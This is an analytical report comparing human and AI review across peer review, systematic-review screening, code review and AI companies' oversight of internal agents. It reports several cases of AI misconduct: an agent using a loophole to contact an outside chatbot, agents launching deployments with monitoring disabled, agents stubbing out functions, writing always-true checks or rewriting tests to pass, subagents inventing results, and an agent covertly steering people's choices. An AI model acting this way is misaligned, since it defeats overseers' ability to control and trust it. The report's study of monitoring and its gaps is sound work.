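For a more objective test, Biswas and colleagues had a model plant 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference. The system's reviews mentioned 64% of them, compared with 43% for reviews from a single prompt. The system caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. Its pass on significance had caught 53%, so the final reviews left out some errors the system had already found. No people reviewed the altered papers and the benchmark didn't count false alarms, so the 64% doesn't show that the system matches the human reviewer in the running example, who is assumed to catch 60%.

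### Expert ratings of individual criticisms

Kim and colleagues compared people and models more directly, using 82 manuscripts that *Nature* or one of its sister journals later published, along with the original human reviews. Agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same early versions, making at most five criticisms each. Then 45 scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms on whether each was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

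| Reviewer | Correct | Met all three criteria | Number that met all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 48% | 544 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 260 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% | 236 |
| Worst human | 79% | 36% | 244 |

The percentages are averages over papers, and the last column counts a criticism twice if two scientists rated it. GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of its criticisms met all three criteria. The best human reviewers supplied about twice as many such criticisms in total. The limit of five criticisms probably explains part of both results, since it pushes a model to raise only its main points, while people could point out as many typos and ask as many small questions as they liked. When Kim and colleagues later let GPT-5.4 raise up to 15 criticisms, the share of good human criticisms it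 matched rose from 27% to 42%, and its precision, as judged by another model, didn't fall.

One AI reviewer seems about as good a substitute for a human reviewer as another person. It raised about 27% of a given human reviewer's criticisms, and a second human reviewer raised 26%. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%, but they would have raised about 61% if their misses had been independent. Three people with independent misses would have raised about 59%. When two AI reviewers each criticised the same paper, about 21% of the possible pairs of criticisms made the same point, compared with about 3% for two people. The three models together missed about 41% of the human criticisms that met all three criteria.

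About 26% of the models' criticisms were points no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of those were correct. The models were particularly good at checking statistics and reading the submitted code. One of the scientists admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes so long.

The AI reviewers' most common weakness was ignorance of a field's conventions. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle-physics paper for not publishing details of its analysis that teams at CERN normally keep internal, as reviewers from the field would know. Another common weakness was overlooking what the paper said. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on air quality hadn't corrected a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to agents losing details when they run out of space and summarise what they have read.

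These ratings have limits too. Two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed about its correctness 86% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.28, and agreed about its significance 60% of the time. The AI criticisms also had a distinctive layout, so the raters could probably identify them. Because all 82 papers were eventually published, the study can't show whether a model would have stopped an unsound one. Newer models may do better, but on a benchmark built from the same data, Claude Opus 4.7 matched 39% of the good human criticisms, compared with 38% for Opus 4.5.

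Authors seem to use AI reviews without fully trusting them. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (Leblanc and Picek, 2026) surveyed authors who had received an extra review from ChatGPT at one of two computer-science venues. Fifty-six responded, about a third of those eligible. Of these, 82% used at least some of the review's suggestions in their final version, even though 68% had noticed inaccuracies in it. One venue publishes short reports on competition entries, and ChatGPT criticised these reports for not being full research articles. Some of this harshness came from the prompt, which told the model to act more like "Reviewer 2", academic slang for a hostile reviewer.

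### Screening studies for systematic reviews

In a systematic review, researchers search for every study on a question and screen the titles and abstracts to decide which to read in full. Traditionally, two people screen each study independently. Sensitivity is the share of eligible studies that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of ineligible studies that the screener discards. Low specificity means people must spend time reading more studies in full, but low sensitivity is worse because usually nobody looks at a discarded study again.

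A single screener misses quite a few relevant studies, which a second screener is meant to catch. *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response* cites an estimate of about 13% missed, and graduate-level researchers in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* missed about 18%.

Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, tested whether a model could take over screening from human reviewers. Their review was about what people communicate with their gaze, and abstracts on that topic often don't make clear whether a study is eligible. The lead reviewer screened 1,131 records, four trained assistants split the same records between them, and several models screened them all. The lead reviewer, the assistants and GPT-5.4 each kept 82% to 83% of the 316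 studies that turned out to be eligible.

The next table shows what happens if a pair keeps every record that either member keeps. The third column is calculated from each member's own misses.

| Pair of screeners | Eligible studies lost | Expected loss if misses were independent | Records to read in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer and assistants | 6 | 10 | 647 |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 9 | 9 | 648 |
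| Assistants and GPT-5.4 | 20 | 10 | 648 |
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 40 | 9 | 548 |

Replacing the assistants with GPT-5.4 lost three more studies, which might be acceptable because the assistants had spent 27 hours screening, while running the model took less than half an hour of a person's attention. Replacing the lead reviewer lost 14 more. Running GPT-5.4 twice was much worse than either, because the second run missed 40 of the 55 studies that the first had missed. This is the clearest measurement so far of the problem with having a model check itself, although the two runs together also kept about 100 fewer records.

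The comparison favours the lead reviewer, because she alone decided which studies were eligible after reading them in full. If she and the assistants understood the topic differently, her understanding counted as correct. The list of 316 could include only studies that she, the assistants or one of two designated model runs had kept, so nobody knows how many eligible studies all of them missed.

The result also depended on how many records the model received at once. GPT-5.4 kept 83% of the eligible studies when it received files of about 100 records, but only 67% when it received all 1,131 together. A published sensitivity therefore applies only to the way the researchers used the model.

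Other studies report much better results. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested a system, otto-SR, on 32,357 records from five reviews. Otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for the researchers, and almost the same specificity (97.9% and 98.1%). If the researchers' figure describes one person working alone, two such people whose misses were independent would together also find 96.7% of the relevant records. The system may therefore have been as good as the traditional pair of human reviewers on those five reviews.

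Sensitivity varies widely. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, it ranged from 77% to 100% across three models and five reviews. The two models in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* had sensitivities of 67.5% and 80%. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, an overview of such studies, reports that results differ more between reviews than between models. A team therefore can't rely on a figure from a review on another topic, even for the same model.

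### Adding a model and removing a person

*Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* describes two rules for combining a model's decisions with a human screener's. In parallel, the pair keeps a record if either selects it, which raises sensitivity. In series, the pair keeps a record only if both select it, which raises precision. Figalová and colleagues' lead reviewer and assistants kept 310 of the 316 eligible studies in parallel but would have kept only 212 in series. A model that works well as a second screener in parallel could cause the pair to miss many eligible studies in series.

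Adding a model alongside a human screener can only increase the number of eligible studies found. In *Charting the Growth of Social-Physical HRI (spHRI)* (2026), one person screened each record, and a set of small models then flagged discarded records for a second look, which recovered 39 relevant papers. This is good evidence for adding a model to a single screener, but it isn't evidence about replacing that person, and the paper calls the models a safety net.

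*AI as a Second Reviewer* (2026) comes closer to testing replacement. It simulated replacing one of two human screeners with GPT-4o and found that the new pairs matched the original decision in over 96% of cases. But when few records are eligible, even a pair that excluded every record would match most of the original decisions. GPT-4o alone had a sensitivity of 80%.

Results suffer more when people are removed altogether. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), a model that screened first the abstracts and then the full texts had a sensitivity of 81%. When people screened the abstracts and the model read only the studies they kept, sensitivity rose to 92%. It rose to 89% when the model skipped the abstracts and read every study in full, but the cost of converting the documents to text went from $37 to $303 and, going by the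 reported scores, precision fell from about 73% to 62%. Much of the benefit of human screening came from not discarding studies too early, and a team can get some of that benefit by using more computing time.

Using a model as the first filter saves the most work, but nobody reviews the records it discards. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), such a filter would have left people with only 14% of the ineligible records but lost 9% of the eligible ones. Some losses at this stage are harmless because people would have rejected the records later anyway. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o kept as few as 58% of the records that people had kept after reading the abstracts, but it kept every study that ended up in the review.

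### How one lost study can change a conclusion

A meta-analysis combines the results of the studies in a review. Suppose 20 equally large trials have tested a painkiller, with about 45 patients each, and each trial measures the benefit with a standard error of 0.30 standard deviations. Nineteen of them average a benefit of 0.12, and the other finds 0.50. The combined estimate and its 95% confidence interval are

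(19 × 0.12 + 0.50) / 20 = 0.139, with an interval of 0.139 ± 1.96 × 0.30 / √20, or 0.008 to 0.270

The interval excludes zero, so the benefit is statistically significant. If the screener misses the trial that found 0.50, its sensitivity is still 95%, but the estimate falls to 0.12, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.255, and the benefit is no longer statistically significant.

The example depends on losing that particular trial. If the screener instead loses one that found 0.12, the estimate barely changes and stays significant, so losing a trial at random would change the conclusion only one time in 20. The risk is greater if the lost studies have something in common. A model might discard trials whose abstracts use older terms for the condition, and those trials might have enrolled sicker patients. Even in the original example, the estimated benefit shrinks only from 0.139 to 0.12, and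 a careful reader would treat the two results as nearly the same.

*Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* found that the papers missed by LLM-assisted screening didn't substantially affect the conclusions of five meta-analyses. When the otto-SR team reproduced and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, a publisher of medical reviews, the system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. The results became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. This suggests that the original human searches and screening missed studies that mattered, although some of the additional studies may have been newer. The result doesn't support removing people, because two people checked every discrepancy before the final analysis.

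### Clinical notes

When a language model drafts a clinical note from a recording of a visit, the human standard is review by the physician who was in the room and who signs the note. Unlike journal reviewers and screeners, she knows what she saw during the examination, including things nobody said aloud. But she may be working from memory at the end of a long day, and omissions are hard to notice in a fluent note. The earlier trials in which physicians accepted most of a model's wrong advice concerned diagnosis, so they give only an indirect reason to doubt her review of notes.

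A model checker with access to the transcript could compare every sentence of the note with what the patient and physician said. Without the transcript, it would probably be of little use, judging by Kumar and colleagues' experiments on what reviewers can see. But the transcript can also cause both models to make the same error. If the patient says she takes 15 milligrams of a drug and the speech-recognition software writes 50, the first model copies 50 into the note, and the second finds 50 in the transcript and approves it. Using models from different developers wouldn't help, because both read the same wrong number. The physician might remember the right dose or realise that 50 is implausible.

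To measure how much a clinician improves draft notes by editing them, researchers need other clinicians, who can listen to the recording, to count the errors in the same notes before and after her edits. Counting her edits isn't enough, because she may reword a correct sentence and leave a wrong one alone. To find out whether a model could replace her, researchers would also need to give the unedited drafts to a model checker and count the errors that remain. Giving it only the notes she had already corrected would instead show how well it supplements her.

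## Surveys and AI developers' disclosures

Few organisations count the errors that remain after review, so much of the evidence on current practice comes from surveys of developers and from figures that AI companies choose to publish.

### Reviewers at one large company

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and then surveyed 2,590 at a large software company with wide access to AI tools. They don't name the company, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and the fourth did the work there as an intern. They emailed 28,130 people who had recently commented on code, and about 9% responded. Overworked reviewers may have been less likely to respond, or more likely because they had complaints.

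Of the respondents, 93% had reviewed pull requests that the company's review bot had commented on, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. Most said AI had improved the quality of their reviews (78%, compared with 4% who said it had made them worse) and made them faster (68%, compared with 11% who said slower).

Newman and colleagues tried four measures of people's use of AI review and exposure to it, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't (a correlation of 0.16).

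The likely reason is that long queues drive people to AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone. This can make a useful tool look useless. Suppose AI lowers the share who struggle from 80% to 60% among 100 reviewers with heavy queues, and from 30% to 20% among 100 with light ones. If 90 of the first group and 50 of the second use AI, 46% of users struggle, compared with 38% of non-users. The bot also comments on non-users' reviews, so they aren't a clean comparison group. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI review hasn't removed the bottleneck, since 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said easier, but it is weak evidence that AI review saves no time.

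Newman and colleagues also asked which other changes had helped. The table includes the five most popular choices and one that few people had tried.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what the change is for | 36% | 26% |
| Someone documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
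| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| Training, or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% |

The last column is biased towards strategies that many people had tried. Most of the few people who had seen training sessions seem to have put them in their top two, although anyone who had seen only two strategies had little choice about which to pick. These are all opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether fewer errors got through.

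The third strategy is rule-writing, and the interviews suggest it still depends on people. One developer said AI review was improving because the person in the loop kept adjusting its instructions. Another found that agents applied documented decisions more strictly than anyone had intended. The second strategy fits the findings of a separate survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and Roy, 2026) found that respondents didn't reject a pull request merely because AI had written it. Reviewers had extra work when a pull request lacked stated reasons, validation or a person who took ownership of it.

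Running several AI passes or agents on one change was also popular, but some interviewees noticed that the passes or agents caught the same issues, consistent with the experiments on shared errors. About 54% of respondents said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient. The survey found helpful strategies for the other main problems with AI review, but none for this worry.

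The answers also depend on whom researchers ask. Newman and colleagues chose most of their interviewees for their heavy review loads, and these reviewers complained that authors ignored comments and repeated mistakes. In the survey, which sampled reviewers at random, more respondents said these problems had become rarer than said they had become more common (31% against 24% for ignored comments). A company that asks only its busiest reviewers may get too bleak a picture, but an average across all reviewers can hide a burden that falls on a few.

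### A survey across companies

Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders ...*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers conclude that human reviewers are overloaded and that coding agents shouldn't check their own work.

In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, but 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% reported both practices.

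"Manually review" can describe a cursory check, however. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they were mostly checking that the code ran and passed its tests. The 82% figure is therefore a poor measure of how carefully people read the changes, as was the share of pull requests with any human review at the company He and colleagues studied.

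Seventy-four percent of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what the AI review tool flags. This check can remove false alarms, but it can't catch errors the tool missed.

Only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clearly defined standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. Another 42% said their organisations applied guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said each team decided for itself. Only 22% said their organisations tracked defects that reached production, so few organisations could tell whether this mattered. More respondents, 30%, said their organisations tracked how many AI tokens they used.

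CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review has to go through a human reviewer until their record improves. This is a sensible way to allocate reviewers' time, though it depends on someone noticing the defects.

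### How much agent activity people read

AI companies also use agents in their own research, and some disclose how they supervise them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles these disclosures for Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper uses "handoff" to mean the transfer of AI research to agents, including the work itself, its review and the decisions about it. Apollo has a stake in the subject. It is building a monitoring tool for coding agents and has run pilots with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its *Reducing the risk*.

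Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. Its automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of agents' sessions) a week, which is one to two in every thousand. The weekly total must therefore lie between

100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million and 100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million

After models filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, people review about 50 a week. That is about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and 0.0001% of 50 million transcripts or 0.00005% of 100 million. The calculation covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

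Pistillo and colleagues infer that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions for review, or 10 to 100 per million. The higher share doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful, because a monitor that raises more false alarms may also escalate more sessions.

All these percentages describe monitoring for misconduct, such as an agent getting around a restriction or sabotaging an experiment, rather than checking the quality of the work. A misconduct monitor would rightly ignore an honest mistake like the missing allowlist entry, and an engineer may read a finished pull request without opening the transcripts behind it.

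A transcript is also a small unit of work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August 2026. With 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, that is three to six minutes of agent time per transcript, or less if some of those agents ran on other platforms. So the 0.0001% doesn't mean people check only one in a million of the agents' finished changes.

Public figures on how people check quality are scarce, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. AI developers disclose more about how much work their agents do. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the code it was merging in November 2026, and that in August Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised it and approved the output. The 26% figure doesn't measure how closely people read the output before approving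 it, and Anthropic has warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

### Can people keep up?

The companies have a strong case that people can't read everything. Reading 50 million transcripts a week, at five minutes each, would take about 100,000 full-time reviewers. Waiting for people also slows the work: Anthropic reports that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time until a person responds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that delegating more AI development to AI systems has sped up the company's work.

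The number of flagged transcripts is a weaker reason for reading only 50, however, because about 200 people working at the same speed could read all 100,000. That might still be a poor use of their time if most flags are obvious false alarms.

Reading unflagged transcripts at random wouldn't help much with rare misconduct. If a monitor missed 100 serious cases among 75 million transcripts, a person would have to read about 750,000 to find one. Random reading works better for measuring quality, because ordinary defects are much more common. If 10% of finished changes contained a defect, a person could estimate that rate to within about two percentage points by carefully reading a random 1,000. The companies' argument about volume is therefore not a good reason to skip sampling the quality of their agents' work.

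Pistillo and colleagues worry that a monitor may share blind spots with the agents it oversees, or even collude with them. The experiments on shared errors make shared blind spots plausible, though they tested answers and code, not misconduct. Some activity also goes unmonitored. OpenAI says it monitors most but not all of its deployment settings, and has disclosed that its agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

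Apollo has tested model reviewers at both companies by planting failures in records of real agent activity. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who read what the monitors escalate. Anthropic says it didn't extensively evaluate its summarisation and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Therefore, nobody outside the companies can say whether those 50 weekly reviews catch most of the misconduct that reaches them.

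In one incident, an OpenAI agent used a loophole to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Most of the delay came after the person had begun the review.

The other incidents occurred in Anthropic's security tests, where its models attacked real targets. According to a letter to Anthropic on US Rep. Casar's website, the earliest incident then disclosed went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter expresses doubt that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

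Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while gathering material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. One person working full time would have needed about 370 years to review those at five minutes each. The wider search found the same four incidents. Anthropic had missed the fourth because its first search didn't include the relevant transcripts, so a better reviewer of the ones it did search, human or model, wouldn't have helped.

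This is a good reason not to rely on a company's account alone. Outside reviewers can also test the company's reasoning. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that this section of Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But outside reviewers can see and publish only what the company allows. Pistillo and colleagues say that most of the decisive evidence in the most extensive independent assessment so far was redacted.

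### Decisions reserved for people

AI companies have delegated decisions to AI less than any other part of their research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still set the broad direction of research, and senior staff and safety committees make consequential decisions such as whether to release a model. In one Anthropic project, however, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful role left for a person was setting the direction.

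It is less clear which decisions the companies have committed to leave to humans as the agents improve. Anthropic is considering whether to require human review and approval of certain decisions but hasn't said which ones.

Human approval may also mean little if the person just accepts what the agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. They don't say how often people would have chosen that option anyway, so it is unclear how much the agent influenced them. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to submit deliberately flawed proposals to the people who approve them and report how many those people reject.

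## Case reports of work shipped without full human review

A case report can show in more detail than a survey how an error got past review or what stopped it, but it can't show how often either happens, because published cases aren't a representative sample. Suppose 1,000 teams stop reading their agents' code and 50 of them suffer serious failures. If ten of those failures reach the news and 20 of the successful teams write about their experience, a third of the published cases are failures, although the true rate is 5%. The published share could also be too low, since nobody reports a failure that nobody has noticed. The people reporting cases also have their own interests, and the three most favourable accounts here come from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and StrongDM.

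### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. It was prone to crashes and memory leaks, partly because it was written in Zig, which leaves much of the memory cleanup to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. The translation took 11 days, using about 50 automated workflows that ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

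The change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read them. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing test suite, which makes between 1.0 and 1.4 million checks, depending on the platform. The tests are in TypeScript, so they ran unchanged on the new version. He merged the change only after the whole suite had passed on every platform, and he confirmed that the tests were really running.

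Two other Claude sessions also reviewed each change. They didn't see the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. For translated files, they compared the new code with the Zig original and with two guides that Claude had written and Sumner had read. In one case, they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but freed memory while a library was still using it.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and correcting the process instead of the code. At one point, Claude replaced functions with empty stand-ins to get code to compile, and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner added a rule telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and says the problem stopped within hours. Models took over most of the error detection, but Sumner also checked that the reviewers were catching discrepancies and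 read a lot of the code himself alongside the original.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Most of the new bugs came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, code inside a Zig assertion (a check that a condition holds) always runs, but release builds leave out the kind of Rust assertion that Claude used, along with any code inside it. As a result, part of Bun's live reloading worked in debug builds but failed in release builds. A reviewer comparing the two versions side by side could easily miss this kind of bug.

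Claude had also left in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the new limit. A comment beside the value marked it as a placeholder, so this fault should have been easier for a careful reader to spot.

Later defect reports don't show how many faults remained. Changelog's *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a digest of code changes, counts 36 security issues patched in the week of the merge. Three weeks later, the maintainers fixed more memory bugs, according to Changelog's *GC fixes, resolver hardening, and CI guardrails* (2026). Some of these bugs may have come from the Zig version, which Claude had copied as closely as it could. In September, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for 202 issues, but that total may include old bugs as well as new ones.

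Prisma, an outside user that runs Bun in its hosting service, confirmed some of the benefits. It tested a script whose memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds on the old version of Bun. On the Rust version, the script ran for 4,096 rounds and peaked at roughly 118 MiB.

Bun was an unusually good candidate for this approach because the old program showed what almost every new line was supposed to do, and a large test suite already existed. A team building a new feature usually has neither.

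### Teams that made human review optional or banned it

StrongDM, which forbids human code review, had to develop its own checks. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the company's agents soon found shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returned "true" to pass a narrow test. An agent could also rewrite a test to match faulty code if the test was in the same codebase.

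McCarthy's team therefore turned to "scenarios", which describe a user's task from start to finish. The team often keeps them outside the codebase. A model judges what share of the attempts at these scenarios would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built imitations of outside services such as Okta, Jira and Slack.

Keeping the scenarios away from the agent makes them harder to game, but it doesn't protect against a misreading shared by the product and the imitation services it's tested against. Under StrongDM's rules, people write no code, so agents presumably wrote those services too. If the product and the imitation of Okta contain the same mistake about expired logins, the product will pass the scenarios and then fail with the real Okta. McCarthy gives no figures on defects. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*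 (2026) raises a different objection, that such a process upends how we assign responsibility for software and that regulation isn't ready for it.

Lopopolo reports that his team's agents at OpenAI produced about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests in five months, and that hundreds of colleagues used the product. Human review was optional. The main problem he describes is that Codex copies whatever patterns it finds in the codebase, including poor ones, so bad patterns gradually spread. For a time, the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up.

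A reviewer of individual changes can easily miss this kind of decline. For example, an agent may repeatedly write its own versions of functions that already exist elsewhere, and each new version may work perfectly. The agent reviewers had to approve each change before it was merged, yet the engineers still found a day's worth of cleanup each week.

To solve this, the team wrote down what it called golden principles, such as using shared code instead of writing a new helper function. Background agents now look for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. In a later talk, Lopopolo described using human feedback and failed builds to keep improving the automated review.

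Lopopolo doesn't report a defect rate either, and says the team doesn't yet know how coherent the design will stay over the years. He defends the team's light checks before merging by saying that its agents can correct mistakes easily. That argument is reasonable for an internal product, but less so where a mistake can't be undone.

### Code that nobody on the team knows

A team can also lose its knowledge of the code while the code still works. One developer, leading a migration from a proprietary scripting language to Python 3, built a pipeline in which a model reviewed every proposed change using internal documentation. The pipeline caught real bugs and cleared the review backlog within a week. Over the following months, the other developers stopped reading code they hadn't written.

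The developer noticed this because technical discussions had become strangely quiet, not because anything had failed. Nobody else understood the new modules well enough to challenge their design. The model reviewed each change separately, so it could not detect when several changes together made the overall design inconsistent.

Suppose five developers each write an equal share of a program's modules, and for each module a colleague is chosen at random to read it closely. If two of the five leave, on average 10% of the modules will have no one left who knows them. If only the author knows each module, that share rises to 40%. It could be higher when agents write the code, since a developer who has only skimmed an agent's work may not know it either.

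Replacing a human reviewer with a model that has the same detection rate would still cause this loss, though it wouldn't show up in escaped errors at first. Later, repairs would take longer and design decisions would get worse. Any remaining human review would also weaken, because people learn much of what is undocumented by reading each other's code. This problem is separate from individuals losing their skill, because even an excellent programmer can't explain a module she has never read.

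The developer kept the model as a first reviewer but now also requires a person to read every change. A change can merge only if that person can explain it without opening it again. Some colleagues have begun competing to find what the model missed. This is one person's account, without measurements. The developer puts much of the blame on a heavy workload that left people no time to explore the code.

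Lopopolo's team instead deals with the same problem by moving as much knowledge as possible into files that agents can read. This may be enough if agents can reliably explain and repair the code, but someone still has to know the system well enough to notice when the files are wrong.

### Outages at Amazon

An outdated file apparently contributed to one of the outages that hit Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four severe incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. According to the Financial Times, an internal document prepared for a meeting originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that reference was removed before the meeting. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a reported plan to require approval from senior engineers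 for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. By its account, only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for letting the engineer's mistake spread so far.

The reports therefore don't establish that unreviewed AI code caused the outages or that Amazon introduced the senior sign-off. In Amazon's account, a person stood between the AI tool and the live system and accepted the tool's advice. A second model reading the same wiki would probably have accepted it too, but a colleague who knew the page was out of date, or a model with access to current documentation, might have objected.

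After an incident in December 2025, Amazon said it had made peer review mandatory for production access at its cloud business, AWS, according to The Stack. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the paper reported two incidents in which the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that was normally required. Amazon acknowledged one limited disruption and, GeekWire reports, attributed it to badly configured access controls.

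### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real and received the answer yes. The airline's lawyers looked for the decisions and couldn't find them.

Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the publicity would deter other lawyers from making the same mistake, but many have made it since. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025, with about 90% from that year. The software vendor Vaquill reported 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

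The count tripled in less than ten months, but lawyers may not have become more careless. The count would also triple if four times as many filings used AI and the share of those with invented citations fell by a quarter. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become more suspicious. The database omits invented citations that nobody caught and those that lawyers found in time.

These cases are weak evidence that review needs human judgment, because a person or a simple program can check whether a court decision exists by looking it up. The failure was that nobody did so before filing. A lawyer who signs a filing without checking its citations is much like a reviewer who approves code without reading it or commenting.

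Confirming that a case exists doesn't show whether it supports the argument. Giving a model access to a legal database doesn't eliminate hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which research tools that retrieve real legal documents hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

### Research papers that failed review

Sometimes a reviewer finds the faults but the system fails to act on them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables has changed. Each agent had $3,000 of model use, access to graphics processors, and six days to work, including a one-day extension. The original authors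 then graded the results as conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired their computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software fault, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on changing data 1 out of 6.

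In the personas paper, the traits seemed hand-picked, the training data was small and poorly justified, and one of the measures might have been circular. In the other paper, the agent tried a few ways of detecting a change, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both papers were also hard to read and offered little that was new.

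The agents' own model reviewer had raised many of the same objections. It saw only the finished document, and in 15 rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither agent started over with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also gave serious objections about as much weight as minor ones, and relied too heavily on an outside AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

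A pipeline that released only the papers its own reviewer accepted would have released neither of these. A reviewer that rejected everything would also have blocked both, and with only two bad papers, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether their reviewer was any more discerning. Checking by a model worked better on a narrower task. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the coordinating agent caught all five before the final draft.

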